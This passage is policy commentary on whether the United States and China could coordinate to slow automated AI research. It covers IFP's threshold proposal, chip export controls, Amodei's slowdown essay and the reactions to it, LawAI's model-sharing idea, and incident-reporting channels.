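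IFP, a Washington think tank, tried in 2026 to find a middle course after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help "pace" automated AI research. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and setting thresholds in advance. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing models. One of IFP's criteria is to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. It also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which it thinks would provide time and leverage.

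To Beijing, this would look like an invitation to negotiate from a permanently weaker position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run *Global Times* made a similar objection in September, calling his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS. Trump objected for the opposite reason, saying that calls for his administration to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead.

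Amodei's position is consistent if he thinks China will bargain only when it cannot win a race. The Soviet example partly supports this, since Moscow accepted limits on offensive weapons partly to stop Safeguard. But Nixon was willing to trade most of Safeguard away, and Chinese leaders have less reason to bargain if the Americans intend to keep the chip controls whatever China does.

LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a way to remove the lead altogether. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so the United States and China could promise to share their best models with each other so that neither would gain a decisive advantage by being first. Its commentary describes a simple version of this idea as "naive". Even with the same models, the two countries would have unequal numbers of chips to run them on. American politics also makes the idea harder, because in September the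 FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would avoid the problem by keeping the talks to an exchange of technical practices and excluding export controls. Both countries would have to do the same thing and neither would have to accept limits, but the exchange would do little to slow a race.

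Even a modest duty to report AI accidents could affect the United States and China unequally. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would first need domestic rules requiring companies in each country to report serious accidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other government. American companies run more of the most advanced systems, so an equal rule would probably produce more American reports than Chinese ones, and a hawk in Washington could call that one-sided.
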